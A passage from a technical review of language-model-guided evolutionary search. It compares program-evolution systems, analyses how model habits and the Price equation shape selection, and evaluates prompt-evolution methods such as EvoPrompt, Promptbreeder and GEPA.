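| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In a fourth domain, the candidates were programs that chain several model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. Random sampling could test 50 designs, and ShinkaEvolve tested about 60. When Gideoni and colleagues re-evaluated the winners ten times, they found no clear difference between the two methods. Both methods' winners did worse on new questions than a hand-written program that asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Each design's score during the search came from only 90 attempts at questions, so selection favoured lucky designs. Retesting the most promising designs on more attempts let random sampling find one that held up on new questions.

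Changing the problem's formulation mattered more than changing the search method. One of the mathematical problems asks for the smallest possible upper bound on a constant. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the study matched it. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions with fewer numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

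The wording of the prompt had a similar influence. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with its own prompt, which contained expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse. People wrote the hints and the new formulation, so some of the credit given to a search system may belong to its designers.

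Both baselines still depend on a capable model, so the study does not favour random mutation. It suggests that at ordinary budgets the model and the problem set-up affect the result more than the method of choosing parents. The evidence is weakened because the team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem and limited the models to short reasoning.

#### The case for selecting parents

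*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) compared weighted sampling of parent programs with always starting from the original program and with hill climbing, which builds on the best program found so far. Hill climbing improved quickly and then stalled, while weighted sampling kept improving and finished ahead of both alternatives. AlphaEvolve also did better in ablations when it kept earlier programs in the loop.

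These results may be consistent with the baseline study if selection mainly helps once the easy improvements have been found. On the touching-spheres problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while ShinkaEvolve and the two baselines reached between 402 and 438 with $20 each. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap does not show the effect of selection alone either.

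Searching with a population can also waste effort. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) analyses 121 runs of four evolutionary frameworks and finds that nearly all the runs added back code they had earlier deleted.

### One model call per round

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, used a single model and no population. The task was to pack a given number of circles of any size into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. In each round, Claude Fable 5.1 received the best program so far, its scores, and the last dozen ideas with their outcomes, then wrote a complete new program. The new program replaced the old one only if its total score over 12 circle counts was higher. Separate code checked every packing.

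After 14 rounds and $27.72 of model use, the search had beaten the published records for ten circle counts between 101 and 114 by 2.4% to 5.4%, but the starting program had already beaten all ten before the first model call. The total over the 12 counts was about 57.4 for the old records, 59.39 for the starting program and 59.98 at the end, so the loop supplied roughly a quarter of the gain.

Some of the old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101, so adding a tiny circle in a gap of the 101-circle packing would have beaten it.

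The rounds still produced improvements, including a switch to starting positions based on a hexagonal grid. The first five rounds cost $4.96 and raised the total by 0.57, while the other nine cost $22.76 and raised it by 0.02. This resembles the stall in ShinkaEvolve's hill-climbing test, but Sander did not run a population-based search for comparison. The search may have been stuck, or the packings may already have been close to the best possible.

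### Stronger agents and the need for a population

Many newer systems replace the single model call with an agent, a model that runs tools and revises its work over many steps. An agent can try several ideas and discard the bad ones within one attempt, so it does some of the selection itself. If the designer's evaluator scores only what the agent submits, the agent's judgement determines which intermediate ideas survive.

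The strongest evidence against using populations comes from formal proof, where a program called Lean checks every step. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary agent that kept a shared population of unfinished proofs. Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof, so a cheaper model ranked the unfinished ones to guide selection. The agent, which could also call a specialised theorem prover named AlphaProof, solved 9 of 353 open problems from a list associated with Paul Erdős. A basic agent, made of separate loops that shared nothing, later solved the same nine, but at a higher cost on the hardest.

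In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) then gave a single loop a better interface to Lean and let it run longer, using the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five of the Erdős problems, it succeeded in 82.5% of attempts at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the full evolutionary system. The comparison leaves out a sixth problem, Erdős 125, which the evolutionary system solved but the single loop failed to solve in all 16 attempts.

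On a large engineering task, a coding agent did much better inside a managed search than alone. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the agent to improve part of OR-Tools, an optimisation library of about 680,000 lines. Working alone for 50 rounds, it improved the solver's score by 4.6% on 300 test problems and by 2.2% on a subset of 60. Inside their system, EvoTrias, the same agent improved the scores by 13.2% and 16.9%. EvoTrias keeps several lines of descent and uses code to choose parents, but it also stores lessons from earlier attempts and suggests new directions when progress stalls, so the population accounts for only part of the difference.

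On a signal-processing task, starting from one direction instead of four lowered the score by 7.7%. On the same task, letting the agent choose parents and lessons, instead of having code choose them, lowered the score from 0.760 to 0.639 and used more computing. With a stronger model, Opus 5, the leading methods tied on 5 of 12 benchmark tasks. Those tasks had little room left for improvement, so we can't tell from the ties whether stronger models make populations unnecessary.

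Developers are still building both kinds of system. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes two recent designs that remove the external search controller, but itself combines long-running agents with a MAP-Elites archive and periodic exchange between populations. Populations currently seem most useful on large tasks with a graded score and plenty of room to improve. A single agent can do as well or better when it gets detailed feedback at every step, as it does from Lean.

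## How the model's habits limit what selection can choose from

Selection can choose only among the candidates that the variation operator has produced, whether the search keeps a large population or a single best program. If a language model keeps writing the same few kinds of program, better kinds may go untested even if the designer's criterion ranks the candidates perfectly.

### Mutation without selection

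Programs in a search can grow alike because one kind scores best or because the model tends to write that kind, and the results alone don't show which. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, separated the two explanations by removing selection. They told a language model to mutate a program, then repeated the instruction on the model's own output until the chain contained 300 valid mutations. They never scored the programs, so every valid one became the next parent.

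The programs steer an agent around a grid, using a small language with conditions, loops, sensor checks and actions such as turning left. The team also recorded each program's structure, which leaves out the particular checks, directions and actions. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same structure as "if there is a hazard on the right, turn right, otherwise turn left".

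The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. In 71% of the chains, the model wrote fewer than 100 different programs. In 87%, it used fewer than 20 different structures, and in those chains more than 93% of the mutations returned to a structure that had already appeared. Another 150 chains used the random branch replacement of classic genetic programming. A typical random chain contained about 270 programs and 143 structures, so the small programming language did not itself prevent variety.

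Some of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* found that deleted code returned in searches with selection, which may have a similar cause.

A few instructions led to much more exploration than the rest. The team ran 30 further chains with each of four instructions, all from the same starting program. The table gives the average number of different programs and structures per chain.

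| Instruction | Programs | Structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

Under the last instruction, most chains kept a single structure from beginning to end. A request for a small mutation should produce little change at each step, but 300 small changes would normally add up. The effect of wording was also hard to predict. From the smallest starting program, five instructions containing "slightly", "minor" or "small" each led to only 4 different programs, while "minor but meaningful" led to 41.

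The choice of model mattered as well. The team tried seven model settings with the same four instructions, running one chain for each combination. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote as few as 6 programs, all with one structure. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning wrote up to 301 programs with 225 structures, more than the random operator produced. Both models tested with and without reasoning wrote more varied programs with it. Single chains are weak evidence about any one model, and when a model often wrote invalid programs, the repeated attempts may have added some of the variety.

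The experiment has other limits. Models have seen far more Python than code in this small language, so they may vary Python more freely. The team compared the form of the programs without running them, and programs with the same structure may behave very differently. All the models were small or released in 2025. The prompt contained the current program but no goal or earlier programs, whereas AlphaEvolve's prompts include earlier programs with their scores, which could help a model avoid repeating them. The results are good evidence that repetition is a common default, but they don't measure how much it harms a complete search.

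*MetaMuse* (2025) gives an example from a search that used selection to design a cache algorithm, which decides what a computer keeps in its fast memory. The model frequently adjusted the function that scores items in the cache and seldom changed other parts of the design.

### Separating selection from transmission

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits the change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to changes between parent and offspring. The second part precisely defines the transmission bias in the earlier example, where selection shortened the packing programs but the operator lengthened them by more.

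Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a general form. Sort the parents into types. Let *q*ᵢ be the share of parents that belong to type *i*, and *q*′ᵢ the share of offspring that descend from that type, whatever the offspring themselves look like. Let *z*ᵢ be the value of some trait in the parents of type *i*, and *z*′ᵢ its average value in their offspring. Then the change in the population's average is

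Δ*z̄* = Σᵢ (*q*′ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) *z*ᵢ + Σᵢ *q*′ᵢ (*z*′ᵢ − *z*ᵢ).

The left-hand sum, the selection term, measures how the average would change if every offspring were identical to its parent. The right-hand sum, the transmission term, measures how offspring differ from their parents.

Suppose half the programs in a population have form A and half have form B. Let *z* be 1 for A and 0 for B, so that the average of *z* is the share of A. B scores better and gets two offspring for every one that A gets. The operator keeps all of A's offspring in form A but rewrites 60% of B's offspring as A.

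One third of the offspring descend from A and two thirds from B. The selection term is (1/3 − 1/2) × 1 = −0.167, because A makes up half the population but produces only a third of the offspring. The transmission term is 2/3 × 0.6 = +0.400, because 60% of B's offspring have turned into A. The total is +0.233, so A rises from 50% to 73% of the population even though the criterion favours B.

If the rates stay the same, A reaches 83% in the next round and 88% in the one after, and B eventually disappears. Each B program leaves 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 offspring of form B, while each A program leaves one offspring of form A, so B's share shrinks every round.

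With a twofold advantage over A, B survives only if the operator rewrites less than half of its offspring. If the operator rewrites 30% of them as A, each B program leaves an average of 1.4 offspring of form B, and the population settles at 60% A and 40% B. In each round after that, selection lowers A's share by 17.1 percentage points and transmission raises it by the same amount. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this kind of equilibrium as a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay.

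Frank agrees with critics that the Price equation is a tautology in the sense that both sides always describe the same change, but he argues that it is useful because it separates the causes of that change. The equation cannot predict later rounds by itself, and the long-run figures above depend on the assumption that the rates never change. But a designer could calculate both terms for any measurable trait, such as program length, from a log that records each program's parent.

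Biologists can often ignore the transmission term. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains that DNA is copied faithfully and mutation is random with respect to function, so the average difference between parent and offspring is usually close to zero. Human learners, however, forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In one of Nettle's simulations, 1,000 singers pass on songs for 20 generations. Singers with complex, unpredictable songs have more prestige and attract more learners, but learners simplify what they hear, so the songs become steadily simpler even though selection favours complexity.

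A language model that reads a program and writes a new version seems closer to these learners than to DNA replication. The same issue had already come up in evolutionary computation. In *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, Altenberg (1995) pointed out that standard explanations of genetic algorithms relied on an unstated assumption that the fitness of parents and offspring is correlated, and he used Price's theorem to make it explicit.

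#### A biased operator in a working search

In *TSGP-2*, Anthes, Geiger and colleagues (2026) tested how an operator's training data affects a search for formulas. Their operator is a small model that they trained from scratch to propose variations of a formula, so they could control what it learned. In the original version, 83% of the training programs behaved like linear functions, compared with 37% in the new version. Both versions used the same selection, building blocks and training procedure.

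On 16 physics formulas, many of them far from linear, about 55% of the original operator's offspring were still linear after 20 generations, although selection was clearly discarding them. The new operator's share was 29%. Searches with the new operator ended with significantly lower errors on 7 of the 16 problems and significantly higher errors on none. The difference was small on 13 real-world datasets, most of which a linear function already fits about as well as a neural network does. The bias therefore hurt results mainly where the good solutions lay outside what the operator usually proposed.

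However, more variety did not always help. The random operator of standard genetic programming proposed the highest share of strongly non-linear formulas, about 20% of its offspring. Most of these fitted the data badly, so they made up only 11% to 15% of the formulas that selection kept.

### Mutation bias in biology

Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, argues that mutation can set a direction for evolution. Evolutionary biologists long thought only selection could do this and treated mutation as a supply of raw material. He compares evolution to a blind robot climbing a mountain. The robot reaches for holds and is more likely to commit to higher ones. If its left limbs reach out more often than its right ones, it climbs upwards and to the left. On rough ground, it may end on a different peak than it would without this bias.

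In a population that waits for each new mutation, the odds that the next lasting change is *j* rather than *k* are approximately

(*u*ⱼ / *u*ₖ) × (*s*ⱼ / *s*ₖ),

where *u* is the rate at which each mutation arises and *s* is the advantage it gives. A mutation that arises four times as often but gives half the advantage is therefore twice as likely to be the next one to take over. Stoltzfus made selection up to 200 times stronger in his simulations without changing the ratio of the advantages, and the odds stayed the same.

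The result changes if the alternatives are already present in the population. Stoltzfus compares the two cases to restaurants. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes cherry every time. At a sushi conveyor with five salmon dishes for every tuna dish, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon, because the dishes pass one at a time. In his simulations, mutation bias had almost no effect once both variants started at as little as 0.5% of the population.

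Experiments on bacteria support the idea. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study of how bacteria evolved resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin. The measured mutation rates varied 30-fold, but a resistant mutant's chance of taking over once it arose varied only about twofold. The two mutants that evolved most often had middling fitness, and how often each mutant evolved closely followed its mutation rate.

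Another study in the review gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In one strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, more than 95% of adaptations to the loss of movement came from the same mutation, whereas another strain adapted through mutations in many genes. The researchers traced the difference to a hotspot, a place in the DNA where one mutation arises unusually often. When they removed the hotspot, the first strain's adaptations no longer depended on that mutation. When they built the hotspot into the other strain, that strain usually adapted through the same mutation.

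A hotspot may speed up adaptation by providing a quick solution. *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* explains that it can also mask fitter solutions that arise less often. A language model that reliably writes a decent standard algorithm might have both effects.

Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, studied the effects of a long-lasting mutation bias in *E. coli*. Single-letter changes in DNA are either transitions or transversions. Ordinary *E. coli* produce more transitions than chance would give, so their ancestors had probably already found many of the useful ones. The researchers deleted DNA repair genes to make strains whose single-letter mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions, then tested about 100 single mutations from each strain. Strains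 with a strong transversion bias had the highest share of beneficial mutations, up to ten times the share in strains with an even stronger transition bias than ordinary *E. coli*. By analogy, switching to a model with different habits after a search stalls might uncover improvements that the original model rarely proposed, although a model's habits are much less regular than a bias between two classes of mutation.

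### How far an archive protects a search

The worked example leaves out the archive. Most searches with language models keep their best programs unchanged, as MAP-Elites does. If B is the better form, it stays in the archive even after the operator has rewritten most of its offspring. The loss calculated in the example applies only when offspring replace their parents, as they do in the searches by Anthes and colleagues.

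A biased operator doesn't necessarily erase what a search has found, but the search still needs more model calls to make progress. Suppose an improvement takes five successive changes to a B program, and the operator turns B into A 60% of the time. Even if every other mutation is the right one and the archive keeps each intermediate version, the search needs 12.5 model calls on average instead of 5. If an intermediate version scores worse than its parent and falls into the same cell, the archive discards it, and the model has to make several of the changes at once.

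An archive also cannot preserve a program the model has never written. If each call has a 1% chance of producing a needed structure, that structure is almost certain to appear within 1,000 calls. With a 0.01% chance, the probability is about 10%. In a FunSearch run of a million calls, the rarer structure would appear about 100 times. AlphaEvolve uses thousands of calls, so it could easily miss the structure if its stronger models were equally unlikely to write it. A search that makes fewer calls to a stronger model is therefore more limited by the model's habits, unless the stronger model is also less repetitive.

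In Stoltzfus's terms, an archive is a buffet that the search stocks from a conveyor. Selection can compare everything already in the archive, so the operator's bias has little effect on that choice. But the bias still affects which programs enter the archive, and the prompt for the next mutation usually contains programs from it. If most of them have form A, the model receives more examples of A to imitate.

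Whether the search eventually recovers from mutation bias depends on the problem. Cano and colleagues explain that when the effects of mutations add up, every upward path leads to the same peak, and the bias changes only the route and its length. When the effects depend on one another, there may be several peaks, and the bias can change which one a population reaches. Changes to a program often depend on one another, so the second case seems more relevant to program search.

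### Remedies and their measured effects

*Directing to Diversify* (2026) lists several methods to counter repetition: similarity checks, organised populations, novelty filters and partitioning the search space. These mainly control what the search stores or which parents it uses. Designers can also affect what the model writes by changing its instructions or training it.

#### Islands, parents and novelty filters

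The value of islands depends on how much programs differ between islands. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this with programs left over from earlier searches. They clustered the programs by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts have similar lists. They then gave each island one cluster, added a few strong programs from other clusters and protected the best of each cluster.

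On one mathematical problem, clustered and random allocation of programs to islands gave similar results when the starting pool included its strongest programs. When the best 20% were removed, the clustered islands kept improving more reliably and finished with a better result than the random ones. Separation helped most when the search still had a long way to go. This fits the theorem by Brandenberger and colleagues that some searches need a varied pool.

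A search can also require varied parents. *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (2026) reports that a sampling method that required distinct parents improved every system in the comparison. ReEvo, which has a model reflect on earlier results before it writes a new candidate, improved the most. Its reflections helped with local refinement but tended to make the model elaborate on a narrow set of successful designs.

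A novelty filter removes repetitive offspring. *ShinkaEvolve* compares the embeddings of new and stored programs to reject close copies, and also uses a language model to judge novelty. *QDEvo* (2026) uses embeddings to keep its whole population varied. A filter avoids testing near-copies, but not the model calls that generate them. If the model almost never writes a certain structure, the filter must reject many programs before one with that structure appears.

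#### Varied prompts and several programs per call

Because prompt wording had a large effect in their experiment, Gurkan and colleagues suggest testing prompts without selection before starting a search. Picking paraphrases at random may not be enough, since most of their 50 instructions led to little exploration. This test measures only variety, so a designer would still have to check that the varied programs score well.

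Another method is to ask for several different programs in one call. Yang and colleagues compared this with separate calls that used the same parent and examples, on a problem where lower scores are better. In searches of about 800 programs each, joint requests reached an average of 0.331 and separate calls reached 0.347. Joint requests also cost less, because the model processes the parent and examples only once.

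On a circle-packing task, Yang and colleagues recorded 495 calls that each requested seven programs. The first program improved on its parent in 9.1% of the calls, and at least one of the seven did so in 32.7%. Requesting more programs would have raised the chance of an improvement even without extra variety. But among about 2,300 pairs of programs from the same call, none were exact duplicates and fewer than 2% were near-copies.

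More programs per call are not always better. TurboEvolve raises the number after three calls in a row produce nothing worth storing and lowers it after three in a row succeed. On the circle-packing task, it reached a score of 2.635 after 212 programs on average, compared with 369 for the best fixed number of programs per call. Both finished with the same average score.

#### Mutation of adjustable strength

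A designer may want small changes when a search is close to a good solution and large ones when it is stuck. The size of an edit is a poor measure of how much a program's behaviour changes, because changing one comparison can alter almost everything the program does, while a long rewrite may alter nothing. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2027) trained a language model in *ELMER* to make changes of a requested strength, measured by their effect on the program's behaviour.

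Their programs are trading policies that decide when to buy and sell. The team ran parent and child on the same market data and measured the share of time steps at which their signals differed. To make training examples, they took good policies, damaged them step by step, and reversed the steps so that each example showed an improvement. They labelled each example low, medium or high by how much the signals differed.

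The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, learned to edit plain-English descriptions of the policies and translate them into code. The team then trained it further on pairs of children from the same parent, teaching it to favour the child whose change was closer to the requested strength.

The model followed requests for low-, medium- or high-strength edits much more closely after training. The correlation between requested and actual strength was 0.018 with prompting alone, 0.310 after training on the labelled examples, and 0.824 after the preference training. Changes to numerical settings made up 86% of low-strength edits but less than 1% of high-strength ones, which more often replaced indicators or rewrote parts of the policy.

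The team then ran 36 searches with each operator and limited each search to 1,000 evaluations. Search progress in the table is the best validation score so far, summed over the whole run, so it is higher when a search finds good policies early. The final column is the average score of the chosen policies on later market data that the searches had not used. Scores are Sharpe ratios, which compare a policy's returns with how much those returns vary.

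| Mutation operator | Search progress | Score on unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded edits | 570 | 0.353 |
| Model with strength words only | 437 | −0.058 |
| Model trained on labelled examples | 528 | 0.481 |
| Same model after preference training | 751 | 0.448 |
| Preference-trained model that writes code directly | 693 | 0.302 |

Better control clearly sped up the search, but it did not raise the average score on unseen data above that of the model trained only on labelled examples. Some of the extra progress may have come from fitting the validation data more closely. The results also cover only trading policies.

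Adjusting mutation strength controls how far a child moves from its parent, but a model can still make large changes in the same few directions. Keeping mutation random and using a model only for selection avoids the model's writing habits altogether, but gives up the informed proposals that made guided mutation attractive.

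## Evolving prompts with a model that also rewrites its mutation instructions

Gurkan and colleagues found that the wording of a mutation instruction matters a lot, so one option is to let the search choose it. AlphaEvolve does this for part of its prompts, but researchers tried it earlier in searches that evolved instructions for a language model.

In these searches, each candidate is a prompt, a piece of text that a model reads before a question, and the model itself does not change. A language model writes new prompts from old ones. A prompt's fitness is usually its accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly after reading the prompt, the prompt's fitness is 0.83.

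### EvoPrompt

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) kept the mutation instructions fixed. Its search starts with some prompts written by people and some generated by a model. Code picks two parents with probability proportional to their scores, and GPT-3.5 combines them and then mutates the result. Each round doubles the population this way, and code then keeps the better half. Most of the selection happens in this cut, because picking parents in proportion to their scores barely favors the better of two good prompts. In a choice between prompts that score 70% and 77%, the better one has only a 52% chance of being picked.

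In a second version, the model changes only the parts where two prompts differ, on the assumption that wording shared by good prompts probably helps. It then combines the changed parts with the best prompt so far.

On seven text-classification datasets, the small model Alpaca-7b averaged 71.1% accuracy with hand-written prompts and 77.1% with the best version of EvoPrompt. Most of the gain came from two datasets where the hand-written prompts did badly. On one, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 75.6%. On three sentiment datasets where the model already scored about 90%, the gain was less than two percentage points.

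### Promptbreeder

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves the mutation instructions as well as the task prompts. Each member of the population contains two task prompts and a mutation prompt, which is an instruction for changing the task prompts. The model uses the first task prompt to work on a question and the second to state the answer.

Let *P* be a task prompt, *M* a mutation prompt and *H* a "hyper-mutation" prompt, and let + mean joining two texts. The two levels of mutation are

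*P*′ = LLM(*M* + *P*)

*M*′ = LLM(*H* + *M*).

The researchers wrote *H*, which does not evolve and reads "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". Suppose the task prompt *P* is "Solve the math word problem" and the mutation prompt *M* is "Explain the instruction as if to a child". Given *H* and *M*, the model might write a new mutation prompt, "Rewrite the instruction in short, simple sentences". The search immediately applies it to *P*, which might become "Read the story. Find the numbers. Work out the answer."

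Selection uses a binary tournament. Code picks two members of the population, scores each on 100 random training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. The population has 50 members, and a run typically lasts 20 to 30 generations.

A mutation prompt has no score of its own. It spreads when code copies it along with successful task prompts, so one that often improves its task prompts should tend to survive. A poor mutation prompt can also spread if it happens to be paired with a strong task prompt.

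The search picks among nine operators at random. Besides the two levels shown above, the model can:

- write a task prompt from the problem description alone, which keeps some candidates close to the original task;
- extend a list of prompts from the current population, or a list of past winners in order;
- read a correct worked solution and infer the instruction that led to it.

Fernando and colleagues left scores out of the population lists because, in early tests, the model did not use them and copied existing entries. One operator sorts the list from worst to best but labels it as running from best to worst, because with an accurate label the model produced new entries too similar to the last one.

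#### Results from 2023

The team tested Promptbreeder with PaLM 2-L, a Google model without instruction training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best evolved prompt reached 83.9%, compared with 60.5% for a detailed hand-written prompt and 80.2% for OPRO, a search with a single fixed mutation instruction. The winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". On a hate-speech task, two long evolved prompts reached 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line instruction. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since later models depend much less on a prompt's wording to answer such questions.

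The evidence that evolving the mutation prompts helped is weaker. On GSM8K, a freshly written mutation prompt produced offspring that scored higher than their parents 42% of the time, compared with 12% for an existing mutation prompt. But with scores based on 100 questions, the standard error for a prompt with a true accuracy of 80% is four points. If parent and offspring were scored on different questions, an offspring as good as its parent would still score higher about 46% of the time. The 42% could therefore mean only that this operator rarely made prompts much worse. The most successful evolved mutation prompt was worded almost identically to *H*, which people had written.

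The team also tested the system with parts removed, in small runs of 10 members and 200 evaluations each. Removing any of the self-rewriting parts usually lowered fitness. Fitness fell most when every member started with the original problem description instead of varied rewrites of it, so initial variety seems to have mattered more than rewriting the mutation prompts.

In another test, the team replaced the description of the hate-speech task with "Solve the Problem". The full system still reached 81.6%, with the labelled answers in effect supplying the missing description. Without the operator that infers instructions from correct solutions, it reached only 64.6%. On GSM8K, where the description was clear, that operator had the lowest success rate of any operator.

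### GEPA

Most of Promptbreeder's operators have no information about why a prompt failed. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, gives the model that information. It works on systems with one or more prompts, and changes one prompt at a time:

1. Code picks a candidate from the pool, runs it on three training questions and records the trace, which includes the model's reasoning and any tool calls.
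2. A feedback function, which the designer supplies, returns a score and an explanation, such as a list of documents that the system failed to find.
3. A model reads the prompt, the traces and the feedback, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
4. Code runs the new version on the same three questions and drops it if the score does not improve.
5. Code scores a surviving version on every validation question and adds it to the pool.

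When the budget runs out, the search returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

GEPA's parent selection resembles MAP-Elites, with validation questions in place of cells. Suppose prompt A answers questions 1, 2 and 3, prompt B answers only question 4, and prompt C answers questions 1 and 2. Code discards C as a parent because A does at least as well on every question. A leads on three questions and B on one, so A becomes the parent 75% of the time and B 25%. Always choosing the prompt with the best average would never select B, even though B answers a question that A misses. On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's method raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always choosing the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1.

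#### One prompt over four versions

In one of GEPA's tasks, a trusted model rewrites a user's private request so that an outside model can help without learning who the user is. The score combines the quality of the answer with how little private information leaks. The table follows one lineage of prompts.

| Candidate | Score | Main content of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.26 | A brief request for a version that protects privacy |
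| 2 | 90.99 | Generalise or omit names, dates, places and links; identify the type of task; keep enough detail for a useful answer |
| 4 | 94.44 | Also summarise long texts from the user, label invented characters as fictional, and replace course codes with general descriptions |
| 5 | 94.67 | Also remove names completely instead of obscuring them, and never repeat the user's text |

The first rewrite added 8.7 of the 12.4 points gained, and the last added only 0.2, although the prompt had grown from two sentences to more than a page. A later version contains examples of details to remove, including a person's full name that the model apparently copied from a training request. GEPA's standard instruction for rewriting prompts is to include "niche and domain specific factual information", which encourages such copying.

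#### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a model's weights using a numerical reward. GRPO ran the system 24,000 times per task. All scores are for Qwen3 8B on test questions.

| Task | Starting system | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
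| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (the privacy task) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's largest leads were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where its feedback listed the documents still missing. GRPO did better on AIME. The budget probably favoured GEPA, since Agrawal and colleagues note that recent GRPO work often uses hundreds of thousands of runs. The results support using GEPA when only a limited number of runs is feasible, but they do not show how the methods compare with a much larger budget.

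GEPA uses most of its runs for validation. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) introduces a successor that expands several parents at once and performs 20 full validations instead of 30. At least one variant of the successor had the best score in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, but a user who had to pick one variant in advance could expect fewer wins.

### Tests of GEPA in 2026

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA with two newer reasoning models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, where GEPA had made its largest gains in 2025, and with Qwen, GEPA returned the starting prompt.

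But the HotpotQA tasks differed. In 2025 the system had to search for documents, and GEPA improved its search queries. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that already included the two it needed. Their result suggests that newer models gain little from extra instructions on how to read and answer, but it provides little evidence on whether GEPA still improves document search.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations. The training, validation and test sets shared no topics, so facts memorised from one set could not help on another. The average reward on 500 test tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, and optimisations with other random seeds also produced significant gains. The reward rose more on the 24 validation tasks, from 0.672 to 0.874.

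Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were answers to training questions. Lumer and colleagues found that these answers did not increase the reward, even on the questions they came from. They attribute the inflated validation score to choosing the best of several prompts on a small set with a noisy judge. A hand-written prompt that followed the same general approach produced most of the gain.

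The team also varied the feedback. Prompts evolved with separate comments on each aspect of a citation kept their improvement on new topics, but those evolved with only one overall number did worse there than the starting prompt. This supports GEPA's central idea and gives the designer a second way to influence the search, because the feedback text affects both what the model writes and what the search keeps.

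### What a fixed set of labelled questions controls

Fernando and colleagues point out that Promptbreeder creates new ways of making variants but evaluates them only with the fitness function that people supplied. In terms of the Price equation, evolving the mutation prompts changes the transmission term but not the rule behind the selection term.

In the 1980s, a program called EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, explain that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. Promptbreeder uses labelled questions instead of a person's judgement at every step, but this works only for tasks where someone has already supplied the answers.

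The scoring criterion strongly affects what the search produces. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it rewarded wrong answers, while requiring the prompt to keep all the information needed for the task. The search found a prompt that mixed trivia about honey and dolphins into the instructions. This prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME problems from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

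Even with a fixed score, evolved prompts need not make sense. When Promptbreeder also evolved worked examples, the examples determined most of the accuracy and the task prompts often drifted into nonsense. The best candidate on one arithmetic dataset had a pair of dates as its first task prompt, so a designer could not learn a useful instruction from it.

#### Lucky winners

Reusing the same questions also rewards luck. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the gain that a search would appear to make even if none of its prompts were better than the first:

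apparent gain ≈ (σ / √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*),

where *n* is the number of validation questions, *k* is the number of prompts tried and σ measures how much the difference between two prompts' scores varies from question to question. The second factor is the same one that describes the best of many random draws in the model by Brandenberger and colleagues.

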